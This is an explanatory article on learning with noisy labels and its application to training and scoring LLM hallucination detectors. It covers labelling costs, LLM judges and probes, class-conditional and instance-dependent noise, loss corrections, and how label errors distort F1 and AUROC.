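# Learning with noisy labels, and its use where reliable labels for checking language model outputs are scarce

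## Why reliable labels for checking model outputs are scarce

Learning with noisy labels is the study of how to train a classifier when some of its training labels are wrong. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, and it usually learns to do this from labelled examples. Both people and automatic labellers make mistakes. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that between 8.0% and 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are wrong. These errors are harmful because a large neural network has enough adjustable parameters to memorise them. It can fit a training set containing any proportion of wrong labels and then perform badly on new cases.

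The same difficulty now affects tools that check the output of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. These tools need examples of sound and unsound output, and someone has to judge whether each example is sound.

### One answer, checked sentence by sentence

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from TRIVIA+, its collection of 3,224 labelled model answers. A model receives a passage about the Battle of Gettysburg and is asked when the battle took place. The passage gives the dates and the town, and says that the battle had the most casualties of the war and that many regard it as the turning point. The model's three-sentence reply gives the correct dates, then places the battle near Gettysburg with "over 50,000 casualties", then calls it the turning point of the Civil War.

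An annotator compares each sentence with the passage and labels it "supported", "contradicted", "not mentioned" or "supplementary" (a remark that makes no claim bearing on the question). The dates and the turning point pass. The annotator labels the sentence with the number 50,000 "not mentioned" because that number doesn't appear in the passage. The whole answer takes the strictest label given to any of its sentences, so it counts as unfaithful.

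Yet 50,000 is close to the figure historians usually give, so the answer would probably pass a test of factual correctness even though it fails a test of faithfulness to the supplied source. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines both tests. Under faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that the reference text does not support. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if at least one claim contradicts the reference or is a specific, checkable statement that is false. A true detail missing from the reference therefore fails only the faithfulness test. Conversely, the TRIVIA+ guidelines instruct annotators to accept a plainly false statement if the article makes it.

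Researchers use "hallucination" for both failures. Which one matters depends on the task, since a summary should be faithful to its document and a trivia answer should be true. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) take a middle position and judge each fact against a source that users have chosen to trust, because sources conflict. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) object in *DeepFact* that for scientific claims, the cited source may itself be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

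### Three forms of detector

A hallucination detector is a classifier or scoring rule that marks a model's output as hallucinated or not. The simplest is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's output. In the prompt that Chen and colleagues wrote, the judge is given the article, the question and the answer, and is asked whether the article supports every part of the answer. The judge may make direct inferences from the article, and is asked to reason step by step before giving a final verdict on whether the answer is hallucinated. Such a judge needs no training labels, but its developers still need labels to measure how well it works.

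A fine-tuned classifier is an existing language model trained further on labelled answers. Chen and colleagues made one from Mistral-7B, which has seven billion parameters. In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models on about 64,000 answers to mark which words are wrong.

The remaining form, the probe, is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations. As it writes, a language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, **h**. The linear probe in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) computes p = σ(**w**·**h** + b), where training sets the weights **w** and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The model has already computed **h**, so the probe adds almost no computation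 and can run as the text appears. More complex probes may not work much better. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found that logistic regression, which uses the same formula, equalled or beat twelve more elaborate designs, at least on paired examples and models of about seven billion parameters.

Some detectors don't learn from labels. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) compares several that rely on the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, or on whether repeated answers to the same question agree. Developers still need correct labels to evaluate these detectors.

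### What careful labels cost

The obvious labeller is a person who knows the subject and reads the material. The price of each label depends mostly on how much reading it takes. Reviewers for *DreamRealm* (2026), a vision-language model project, only had to judge whether a picture supported a proposed response. They made 500 of these judgements an hour, at CNY 0.0568 (less than one US cent) each.

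Text takes longer to check. Min and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour to check model-written biographies against Wikipedia. A biography of 110 to 155 words contained about 26 to 41 separate facts, and checking it cost $4. For *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (2023), three freelancers each spent 10 to 20 minutes per sample, and 150 samples cost a little over $3,700. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided the largest expense in checking summaries of novels by hiring people who had already read the books for pleasure. Even so, checking five summaries of one book took about 11 hours and cost about $200.

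Specialist work costs even more. Two experts spent 21 days, or roughly 170 to 250 person-hours, on *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of AI agents on legal tasks. Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 hours from PhD-level specialists, at about $30 an hour, to check claims in long AI-written research reports. That is nearly $20 for each of the 621 claims in their test set, although the hours include several rounds of review. A single hard claim could take hours. Second opinions were hard to get because annotators were slower and less reliable outside their own branch of language-model research, even on a neighbouring one.

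Paying these specialists did not guarantee correct labels. Working unaided, they correctly labelled only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers. Four in five of those claims contained a planted error, so the score mostly reflects errors they missed.

Each human label also applies to a particular output. Du, Xiao and Li (2024) point out in *HaloScope* that labelling has to continue as models and their outputs change. They built their detector from unlabelled text because, they say, labelled data is scarce.

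### Cheaper labels and how they go wrong

Hiring less specialised workers is the least drastic way to cut labelling costs. Chen and colleagues trained 18 fluent English speakers over two rounds, after which an individual annotator was correct about 77% of the time. They suspected that the length of the documents caused the errors. To compensate, they collected up to six votes per sentence, which works well against mistakes that only a few annotators make but poorly against a misreading that most of them share.

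LLM judges cost far less than human annotators. Rykov and colleagues estimate that labelling their dataset of some 70,000 answers with GPT-4o cost $535, while human labelling of a comparable set of about 6,000 answers cost around $3,000. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) also prefers GPT-4o to human experts because it costs less. But a judge's errors tend to be in one direction. When Valjakka and colleagues gave judges a faithfulness-style prompt and compared the verdicts with human labels for factual correctness, 381 of GPT-5.4's 385 errors were false alarms. Most of this bias disappeared when the prompt asked for contradictions and false claims instead, so much of the apparent poor judgement came from a mismatch between the prompt and what the humans had labelled.

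Many datasets have short reference answers, and a program can label a model's answer by its resemblance to the reference, often using ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that two texts share. This can mislabel answers, because a correct answer that runs to a paragraph overlaps little with a two-word reference, while a wrong answer may differ from the right one only in a date. The labels also depend on the score above which an answer counts as correct. Valjakka and colleagues found that the cut-offs that best matched human labels on their own data were between 0.03 and 0.07, whereas some detector papers they list used 0.3 or 0.5.

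The easiest way to get labels is to ask the model how confident it is in its answer, or whether the answer is true. But a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it confidently. Du and colleagues found that such self-assessments separated true from false answers barely better than chance. They tested small models from 2022 and 2023, so the result may not hold for current ones.

### How to describe the errors

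The clean label of an example is the correct one, and the noisy label is the recorded one, which may be wrong. Label noise means errors in the labels, not in the inputs. The noise rate is the share of examples whose recorded label is wrong, either overall or within one class. A transition matrix gives more detail, because its entry T(i, j) is the probability that an example whose correct class is i has the recorded label j. With two classes, sound and hallucinated, the share of sound answers recorded as hallucinated and the share of hallucinated answers recorded as sound determine the whole matrix.

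Label noise is class-conditional if the probability of each error depends only on the correct class. Class-conditional noise is symmetric if the error rate is the same for every class. Noise is instance-dependent if the probability of an error varies with the example itself.

| Noise | Sound, recorded as hallucinated | Hallucinated, recorded as sound | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 15% | 15% | Slips in data entry |
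| Class-conditional | 15.8% | 19.4% | A labeller that misses errors more often than it raises false alarms |
| Instance-dependent | 5% on short answers, 25% on long ones | 10% on short answers, 40% on long ones | An annotator who tires over long documents |

The class-conditional figures are real, and the others are invented for illustration. Obeso and colleagues labelled names, dates and citations with an LLM that could search the web. To test it, they planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. It caught 729 (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the details they had left unchanged.

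Error rates like these do more harm when hallucinations are rare. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 details are hallucinated. At the measured rates, the labeller catches about 161 of them, misses 39, and wrongly flags about 126 of the 800 sound details. The overall noise rate is only 16.5%, but 126 of the 287 details labelled as hallucinated, or 44%, are sound.

This labeller probably catches some errors more easily than others, since a wrong birth year for a famous person is easier to look up than an invented footnote. The noise is therefore probably not class-conditional, which would require every error to be equally easy to catch. Chen and colleagues expect the labels that detector builders use, whether from annotators or LLM judges, to carry instance-dependent noise, meaning noise that varies with the example. Song and colleagues observe that most existing methods address noise that does not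 depend on the example, because instance-dependent noise is harder to model. This mismatch causes much of the difficulty in applying the established methods to hallucination detection.

### How to score a detector

Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated outputs that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either is low. On TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues' LLM judge had a precision of 0.601 and a recall of 0.821, for an F1 of 0.694. As a baseline, a detector that flagged every answer would have perfect recall, a precision of 0.35 and an F1 of 0.52, because about 35% of the answers in TRIVIA+ are hallucinated.

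Probes and many other detectors produce a score, so their F1 depends on the threshold the user sets. AUROC, which doesn't require a threshold, is the probability that the detector scores a random hallucinated output above a random non-hallucinated one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The self-assessments that Du and colleagues tested had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.57.

All of these measures treat the test labels as correct. Errors in training labels change the detector itself, while errors in test labels distort only its score. If the training errors are random, the detector may average them out and become more accurate than the labels it learned from. But if the labeller flags every true detail that the reference omits, the detector learns to do the same. On a test set with 15% of its labels flipped at random, a perfect detector would appear to be 85% accurate, while a detector that reproduced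 all of the labeller's mistakes would appear to be 100% accurate. Such inflated scores are a real risk when the same LLM, or a closely related one, supplies both the detector and the test labels.

### When there may be no correct label

Definitions of label noise assume that each example has one correct label, but some examples do not obviously have one. In one case from the TRIVIA+ guidelines, an article says that "Docter" defended plans for a fifth *Toy Story* film, and the model's answer calls him Pete Docter, Chief Creative Officer of Pixar. The guidelines prescribe "not mentioned" because the article does not give his job. A reader who considered the job title harmless background could reasonably choose "supported", which would reflect a different standard for support rather than an error such as misreading a date.

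Annotators disagree often enough to affect results. On TRIVIA+ answers with three independent votes, agreement was 0.46 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues let readers label claims "partial support" or "can't verify", and readers used one of these labels for 17% of the claims in GPT-3.5-Turbo's summaries. Kim and colleagues dropped such claims when they tested automatic raters, because the labels were too subjective. This made the test cleaner, but a detector in use will still have to classify such claims.

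Agreement between annotators doesn't prove that their labels are correct. Huang and colleagues noticed that a second annotator from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without improving the labels.

### The kinds of evidence

Theorems establish what follows if label errors fit a stated pattern, usually class-conditional noise, including when a correction can undo their effect. Whether real errors fit that pattern has to be tested with data. In some experiments, researchers corrupt clean labels themselves, so they know every correct label and can measure the harm at each noise rate, but only for the kind of noise they injected. Other experiments use naturally occurring errors, which are more realistic but harder to count. Experiments with a trusted set, a small batch of carefully verified labels, measure how much a little reliable labelling helps.

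Studies of language models test whether findings from other classifiers also hold for models that have learned a great deal before training on flawed labels. Audits, in which people re-examine existing labels, measure how often the labels are wrong and in which direction, but not how the errors affect a detector trained on them. Only experiments on hallucination detectors measure that effect directly, and they are recent. Chen and colleagues (2026) knew of no earlier study of how vulnerable such detectors are to errors in automatically produced labels.

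## What theory proves about learning from wrong labels

Some label errors average out as data accumulate. Others bias a classifier no matter how many labels it is trained on, but a developer who knows how often these errors occur can remove the bias. Theorems on label noise distinguish these cases, and a single LLM judge can illustrate most of them.

### The error rates of one judge

The judge that Chen and colleagues tested on TRIVIA+ caught 82.1% of the hallucinations (its recall), and 60.1% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated (its precision). We can calculate its false-alarm rate from these figures if we assume that 35% of the test answers were hallucinated, as in the whole dataset. The judge then correctly flagged 0.35 × 0.821 = 28.7% of all answers. It flagged 28.7% / 0.601 = 47.8% of all answers in total, so the other 19.1% were sound answers flagged by mistake. Since 65% of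 all answers were sound, the false-alarm rate was 19.1% / 65%, or about 29%. These rates imply an accuracy of 74.7%, close to their reported 74.9%, so the assumed base rate is about right.

| Per 1,000 answers | Judge's label: hallucinated | Judge's label: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually hallucinated | 287 | 63 | 350 |
| Actually sound | 189 | 461 | 650 |
| Total | 476 | 524 | 1,000 |

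A developer who trusted these labels would conclude that about 48% of the answers were hallucinated. If m is the judge's miss rate (0.18), f is its false-alarm rate (0.29) and π is the true share of hallucinations, the apparent share is f + (1 − m − f)π. The developer can therefore recover the true share by subtracting f from the apparent share and dividing by 1 − m − f, which gives (0.476 − 0.29)/0.53 = 0.35. This correction requires accurate error rates. A developer who believed that f was 0.25 would get 40% instead of 35%.

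The calculation assumes class-conditional noise, which is a simplification because the judge's error rates probably vary with passage length. Its F1 fell from 0.71 on passages under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on passages over 5,000.

### Random flips below one half

The oldest result concerns symmetric noise, in which each label flips independently with the same probability η, which is below one half. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed this model in 1988, as Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues recount in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). Suppose a learner has N candidate rules, one of which is always correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest recorded labels.

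A rule with a true error rate of e disagrees with a recorded label if the rule is wrong and the label did not flip, or if the rule is right and the label did. The probability of this is

e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + e(1 − 2η).

The perfect rule disagrees at rate η. Noise therefore raises every rule's disagreement rate without changing their order, but it shrinks the gap between the perfect rule and a flawed one from e to e(1 − 2η). The learner needs enough labels to see the smaller gap. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error,

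n ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / [e²(1 − 2η)²]

labels are enough to reject every rule with an error rate of e or more, with probability at least 1 − δ. The cost of noise is the factor 1/(1 − 2η)². It is 4 when a quarter of the labels flip and 100 when 45% do. At 50% the labels are coin tosses, and no number of them helps.

Finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels often requires too much computation to be feasible. In practice, training instead minimises a loss, which is a smoother penalty for each prediction. This substitution causes some of the difficulties below.

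### Correcting for unequal error rates

The judge's two error rates differ, which raises the number of labels needed and also makes a classifier trained on them flag too many answers. Let p be the probability that an answer with certain features is hallucinated. The judge labels such an answer hallucinated with probability 0.29 + 0.53p. A classifier that learns the judge's labels perfectly will flag the answer when that probability exceeds 0.5, which happens when p exceeds 0.40. It therefore flags answers with p between 0.40 and 0.5, which are more likely sound than hallucinated, and more labels from the same judge will not correct this.

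Natarajan and colleagues derive the shifted threshold, (½ − f)/(1 − m − f), and offer two remedies for noise whose rates are known and sum to less than 1. One is to weight the two kinds of mistake differently. Failing to flag an answer that the judge labelled hallucinated gets a weight of (1 + m − f)/2, and flagging one that the judge labelled sound gets (1 − m + f)/2. In the example, these weights are 0.445 and 0.555. A developer can get the same effect by estimating the probability that the judge would flag an answer, and flagging the answer only if that probability is above 0.555.

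Their other remedy replaces the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −ln q, where q is the probability that the classifier gives to the recorded label. For any prediction, let ℓ_H be the loss if the correct label is "hallucinated" and ℓ_S the loss if it is "sound". The aim is to find substitutes, c_H and c_S, to apply when the judge's label is "hallucinated" or "sound", so that the judge's errors cancel on average:

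0.82 c_H + 0.18 c_S = ℓ_H (for answers that are truly hallucinated)

0.29 c_H + 0.71 c_S = ℓ_S (for answers that are truly sound)

Solving the two equations gives

c_H = (0.71 ℓ_H − 0.18 ℓ_S)/0.53 = 1.34 ℓ_H − 0.34 ℓ_S

c_S = (0.82 ℓ_S − 0.29 ℓ_H)/0.53 = 1.55 ℓ_S − 0.55 ℓ_H.

In general, c_H = [(1 − f)ℓ_H − mℓ_S]/(1 − m − f), and swapping the two classes and the two error rates gives c_S. The correction gives the loss for the observed label a weight above 1 and subtracts a multiple of the loss for the other label, which removes what wrong labels contribute on average. The expected corrected loss equals the clean loss for every prediction, so the same classifier minimises both.

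This correction increases variance. Natarajan and colleagues prove a bound in which the sampling error is proportional to 1/(1 − m − f) and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. For the judge, 1 − m − f is 0.53, so matching the error from correct labels takes 1/0.53², or about 3.6, times as many labels, and 1,000 of the judge's labels are worth roughly 280 correct ones. When both error rates equal η, the factor becomes 1/(1 − 2η)², as in the symmetric case. Van Rooyen and Williamson extend the idea to any known corruption that a learner can reverse, partly so that buyers can compare the value of different datasets. Rykov and colleagues estimate that a human label costs about 65 times as much as one from GPT-4o, so replacing each human label with 3.6 model labels would still be much cheaper, provided that the errors are class-conditional.

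### Backward and forward correction

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extend the corrected loss to any number of classes. They collect the losses for all possible labels in a vector **ℓ** and multiply it by the inverse of the transition matrix T. They call this backward correction because it steps back through the noise process. The proof is that averaging over the recorded labels multiplies the result by T, and T T⁻¹**ℓ** = **ℓ**. For the judge, T has the rows (0.82, 0.18) and (0.29, 0.71), and its inverse has the rows (1.34, −0.34) and (−0.55, 1.55), the same weights as before.

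When the rows of T are nearly alike, backward correction produces extreme weights that change a great deal with small errors in the estimated rates. For a judge that caught 60% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 45% of sound answers, the weights would be 3.7 and −2.7. Patrini and colleagues suggest blending T with the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming less noise.

The corrected loss can also fall below zero. Suppose the judge labels an answer hallucinated and the classifier agrees with 99% confidence. Then ℓ_H is 0.01 and ℓ_S is 4.61, so the corrected loss is about −1.55. As the classifier's confidence approaches 100%, the corrected loss falls without limit. A large network can therefore push the total loss down by memorising its labels, without learning anything that carries over to new answers. *SIGUA* (2018) identifies these negative losses as a cause of overfitting.

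Forward correction avoids the inverse by adding the noise to the predictions. If the classifier gives an answer a probability p of being hallucinated, the predicted probability that the judge flags it is 0.29 + 0.53p. The training loss is then −ln(0.29 + 0.53p) when the judge flags the answer and −ln(0.71 − 0.53p) when it does not. These losses are never negative and cannot exceed 1.24 and 1.71 respectively, whereas ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit.

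The proof uses the fact that expected cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual ones. The corrected predictions match the probabilities of the judge's labels when T⊤**p̂** = T⊤**p**, where **p̂** holds the predicted class probabilities and **p** the true ones. Since T is invertible, this requires **p̂** = **p**. The guarantee is weaker than the one for backward correction because it covers only the best possible classifier, not the loss of every classifier. It also assumes a model flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. Forward correction still did better than backward correction in Patrini and colleagues' experiments.

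### Identifying the error rates

Both corrections need m and f, which can't be determined from a count of the judge's labels. An apparent hallucination rate of 48% fits the example, but it also fits a perfect judge and a true rate of 48%. It fits a true rate of 25% too, if the judge catches 82% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 36% of the other answers. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) studies a broad family of corruptions that includes class-conditional noise. In that family, the noise parameters are not identifiable without assumptions about the clean data.

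One such assumption is that each class has "perfect examples", whose features make the correct label certain. If the noise is class-conditional, the judge flags an answer that is certain to be a hallucination with probability 0.82 and one that is certain to be sound with probability 0.29, and the probabilities for all other answers fall in between. A developer can therefore train a classifier to predict the judge's labels and estimate the judge's error rates from the highest and lowest probabilities the classifier predicts. Patrini and colleagues prove that this method works for any number of classes if perfect examples exist and the classifier models the recorded labels accurately.

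For hallucinations, the method may overestimate how often the judge catches them. The answers whose features make them certain hallucinations are likely to be blatant, such as a reply that gives the wrong century, and a judge probably catches more than 82% of those. A trusted set that resembles the ordinary answers can be used to estimate the matrix directly, without perfect examples.

### Losses that tolerate symmetric noise

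For symmetric noise, some losses need no correction and no knowledge of the noise rate. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, credit Ghosh and colleagues with the condition: the losses that a prediction would incur under each possible label must add up to a constant, C. With two classes, a prediction that incurs a loss ℓ under the correct label incurs C − ℓ under the wrong one. If labels flip at rate η, the expected loss is

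(1 − η)ℓ + η(C − ℓ) = (1 − 2η)ℓ + ηC.

This is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so noise cannot change which classifier has the lowest expected loss. The argument works for any set of candidate classifiers, however limited. With K classes and errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, the multiplier is 1 − ηK/(K − 1), which is positive as long as the noise rate η is below (K − 1)/K. With ten classes, the result therefore holds if fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong.

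Absolute error, 1 − q, meets the condition. A classifier that gives an answer a probability p of being hallucinated has a loss of 1 − p under one label and p under the other, which always add up to 1. Cross-entropy does not meet the condition, because its two losses add up to 1.39 when p is 0.5 and to 4.62 when p is 0.99. Flipped labels therefore add a penalty that grows with the classifier's confidence and can change which classifier has the lowest loss.

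Cross-entropy can still succeed under symmetric noise, where each binary label is flipped with probability η < 1/2. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, minimising it yields the probability that the recorded label is positive, η + (1 − 2η)p, where p is the probability that the true label is positive. This exceeds one half exactly when p does. Cross-entropy can fail when the model is too simple to represent these probabilities, or so large that it memorises a finite set of labels.

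The losses differ in how strongly one example pulls on the classifier's score (its log-odds) during training. If q is the probability the classifier gives the recorded label, the pull is 1 − q for cross-entropy and q(1 − q) for absolute error. Suppose a partly trained classifier gives the recorded label a probability of only 1%, as it often will if the label is wrong. The pull is then 0.99 under cross-entropy and about 0.01 under absolute error. A wrong label therefore has almost no effect under absolute error, but the same is true of a correct label on a difficult example. This makes absolute error hard to train with, as Hu and Ma (2026) note in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*.

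Two popular losses compromise between cross-entropy and absolute error. Generalized cross-entropy is (1 − qʳ)/r, where r lies between 0 and 1. It approaches cross-entropy as r approaches 0 and equals absolute error when r is 1. At r = 0.7, the pull in the example is about 0.04, and the two-class losses add up to between 1.10 and 1.43. Symmetric cross-entropy, which at least one hallucination detector uses, adds to cross-entropy a second term with the roles of label and prediction reversed. "Symmetric" refers to this exchange of roles, and the total loss does not satisfy the constant-sum condition. The second term contains the logarithm of zero, which the loss's designers replace with a fixed negative number, so the term reduces to a multiple of absolute error.

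Both compromises give up part of the guarantee to make training easier. When Hu and Ma trained image classifiers with generalized cross-entropy, accuracy rose quickly and then stalled or fell under several kinds of noise, a sign that the networks had started to memorise wrong labels. A newer family, asymmetric losses, relaxes the condition. Whenever one label is more common than any other for the same input, minimising an asymmetric loss must lead to that label.

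None of this removes the bias from the judge's unequal error rates. Under a constant-sum loss, the judge's noise multiplies the loss on truly hallucinated answers by 1 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.64 and the loss on sound answers by 1 − 2 × 0.29 = 0.42. Misses therefore count about 1.5 times as much as false alarms, and the detector flags answers once p passes 0.40, as before. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) likewise concludes that the plain count of mistakes and a linear loss both tolerate symmetric noise but not noise that differs between the classes.

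### A case where convex losses fail

Boosting builds a classifier by adding up simple rules, at each step giving more weight to the examples that the current total gets wrong. AdaBoost, the best-known version, is very sensitive to label noise. In a 2010 paper, Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved that this weakness extends to every booster that minimises a "convex potential", a class of bowl-shaped losses that includes logistic loss. For any such booster and any symmetric noise rate between zero and one half, they constructed data that simple rules classify perfectly without noise, but the booster does no better than chance on that data when noise is added at that rate.

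Four points of the kind they used show how this happens. Each has two features and a true label of "positive". One lies at (1, 0), one at (0.01, 0.05), and two at (0.01, −0.01). A linear rule computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts "positive" if the result is above zero. The first feature alone classifies all four correctly. If each point stands for many examples and 10% of their labels are flipped, minimising the logistic loss gives about w₁ = 2.3 and w₂ = 18.8. The two points at (0.01, −0.01) then score −0.16, so the rule misclassifies half of the data.

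The point at (1, 0) causes this. A very high score there would produce a large loss on the 10% of its labels that contradict it, so w₁ has to stay near 2.3. That is too small to give the other three points scores far above zero. Raising w₂ helps the point at (0.01, 0.05) five times as much as it hurts each of the two points at (0.01, −0.01), and the minimum of the loss misclassifies those two. Without noise, nothing would keep w₁ from growing.

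A model flexible enough to score each point separately would avoid the problem. So would the corrected loss with a known noise rate, because its expected value equals the clean loss. The linear or "unhinged" loss tolerates symmetric noise even though it is convex. The theorem does not cover it because it has no lower bound. Linear probes usually minimise the logistic loss, so the theorem applies to them in principle. But it concerns data constructed to make the learner fail, and it does not imply that probes will fail on ordinary activations.

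### How class-conditional noise changes AUROC

AUROC depends only on how a detector orders the answers, so the shifted threshold does not affect it. Errors in the test labels do change it, and Menon and colleagues prove by how much. Let a be the share of answers labelled hallucinated that are actually sound, and b the share of answers labelled sound that are actually hallucinated. In the example, a = 189/476 = 0.40 and b = 63/524 = 0.12.

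Measured AUROC compares a random answer labelled hallucinated with a random answer labelled sound. If A is the detector's true AUROC, there are four cases:

| True classes of the pair (labelled hallucinated, labelled sound) | Probability | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, sound | (1 − a)(1 − b) = 0.53 | A |
| Sound, hallucinated | ab = 0.05 | 1 − A |
| Hallucinated, hallucinated | (1 − a)b = 0.07 | ½ |
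| Sound, sound | a(1 − b) = 0.35 | ½ |

Adding up the cases gives

measured AUROC = (1 − a − b)A + (a + b)/2,

or, more simply, measured AUROC − ½ = (1 − a − b)(A − ½). A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would measure 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.30, or about 0.645. One with a true AUROC of 0.90 would measure 0.69, and a perfect one only 0.74. The noise pulls every score toward 0.5 and roughly halves the differences, but it keeps the detectors in the right order. A developer who knows a and b can also reverse the formula and recover the 0.80.

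The result applies to training as well, since the scoring rule that maximises AUROC on the noisy distribution also maximises it on the clean one. The same holds for minimising the balanced error, which is the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Menon and colleagues present evidence that balanced error is essentially the only threshold-based measure with this property. The threshold that gives the best F1 on noisy labels, for example, may not give the best F1 on clean ones. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) uses the property shared by AUROC and balanced error to train classifiers for both measures without estimating the noise rates.

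Even with perfect labels, a detector may not be able to reach an AUROC of 1, because some answers are ambiguous given their features. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) bounds the error in estimating the highest AUROC that any detector could reach. Its estimator can use the average of repeated noisy labels for each example. With k labels for each of n examples, the estimation error is of the order k^(−1/2) + n^(−1/3). Halving the second term takes eight times as many examples.

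### Errors that depend on the answer

In the AUROC table, the ½ for pairs of the same class assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the detector's scores. Instance-dependent noise can break that assumption. A detector that copies the judge's verdicts has a true AUROC of (0.82 + 0.71)/2 = 0.765, but its AUROC measured on the judge's labels is 1. A better detector, with a true AUROC of 0.80 and scores unrelated to the judge's errors, has a measured AUROC of 0.645, so the judge's labels wrongly rank it below the first.

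Loss correction breaks down in a similar way. Suppose that a quarter of the sound answers come with very long passages, and that the judge wrongly flags 65% of these but only 17% of the other sound answers. Its overall false-alarm rate is still 29%. If an answer about a long passage has a 10% chance of being hallucinated, the judge flags it with probability 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.667. A correction based on the average rates then estimates the chance of hallucination as (0.667 − 0.29)/(0.82 − 0.29), or 71%. For an answer about a short passage with the same 10% chance, the correction gives an impossible −10%.

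Collecting more of the judge's labels cannot reveal the mistake. The judge might flag certain answers 66.7% of the time because it often errs on long passages, even though each answer has only a 10% chance of being hallucinated. It would flag them just as often if it had its usual error rates and each answer had a 71% chance of being hallucinated. The right verdict is "sound" in the first case and "hallucinated" in the second, so no algorithm that sees only the answers and the labels can be right in both. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan give the general formula, p(x) = [r(x) − f(x)]/[1 − m(x) − f(x)], where p(x) is the probability that answer x is hallucinated, r(x) is the probability that the judge flags it, and f(x) and m(x) are the judge's false-alarm and miss rates on x. Recovering p(x) requires both error rates for that particular answer.

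Positive results can be proved under further assumptions. Suppose the probability of an error varies between answers, but for any given answer it is the same in both directions and always below one half. Then the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the clean ones. This covers a labeller who makes more mistakes on long answers but is not biased toward either verdict. It does not cover the judge in the example, which is biased and has a false-alarm rate above one half on long passages.

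Even that assumption is not enough to preserve AUROC. To preserve the ranking, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan require errors to be most common where the correct label is most uncertain and to become rarer as the case becomes clearer. They also require a technical condition on the difference between the two error rates. This plausibly describes a careful human who hesitates over borderline cases, but not a judge that makes more errors on long passages, because length can make an answer hard to check without making its correct label less certain. In the example, the judge flags the long-passage answer 67% of the time, but flags a short-passage answer with a 50% chance of being hallucinated only 50% of the time. It therefore ranks the long-passage answer as more likely to be hallucinated than the short-passage one, although the long-passage answer is safer.

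### When ignoring the noise is nearly optimal

If a developer has only noisy labels and knows nothing about the errors, the best policy may be to train as though the labels were correct. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, subtitled *Ignorance Is Bliss*, prove a version of this for noise that can vary with both the class and the example. They start from the relative signal strength, which measures how much of the evidence for the right verdict survives in the noisy labels. With two classes, it is

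(r(x) − ½)/(p(x) − ½),

or zero if the two probabilities lie on opposite sides of one half. With the judge's average error rates, an answer that is certain to be hallucinated has a strength of 0.64 and one that is certain to be sound has a strength of 0.42. Answers with a p between 0.40 and 0.50 have a strength of zero, since the judge flags them more often than not. The answer about a long passage also has a strength of zero.

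Suppose the strength exceeds some level κ for all but a share ε of the examples. Zhu and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee an excess error (its error rate minus the best possible one) below ε/2 plus a term of order 1/(κ√n), which vanishes as the number of labels n grows. They also prove that the simplest policy, choosing the classifier that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels, has an excess error of at most ε plus a similar vanishing term that grows with the complexity of the set of classifiers. If ε is 10%, this policy with unlimited labels comes within 10 percentage points of the best possible error rate, while no method that learns only from the noisy labels can guarantee a gap smaller than 5 points.

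This is consistent with the case for loss correction, because the lower limit applies to learners with no other information. A developer who knows that the noise is class-conditional, and knows its rates, can recover the right verdict on answers with a p between 0.40 and 0.50. A "nearly optimal" learner can also be inaccurate. If the judge's labels are misleading on a third of the answers, the guarantee permits an extra error rate of a third.

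Zhu and colleagues also prove exactly when noise leaves the best classifier unchanged. If the features always determine the correct label, it is enough that the correct label remains the most probable recorded label for every example. A judge with fixed error rates meets this condition, since 0.82 and 0.71 both exceed one half. If no limit is placed on how uncertain the features can leave the correct label, the noise must spread errors evenly over the wrong classes. The judge does not meet this stricter condition because its two error rates differ.

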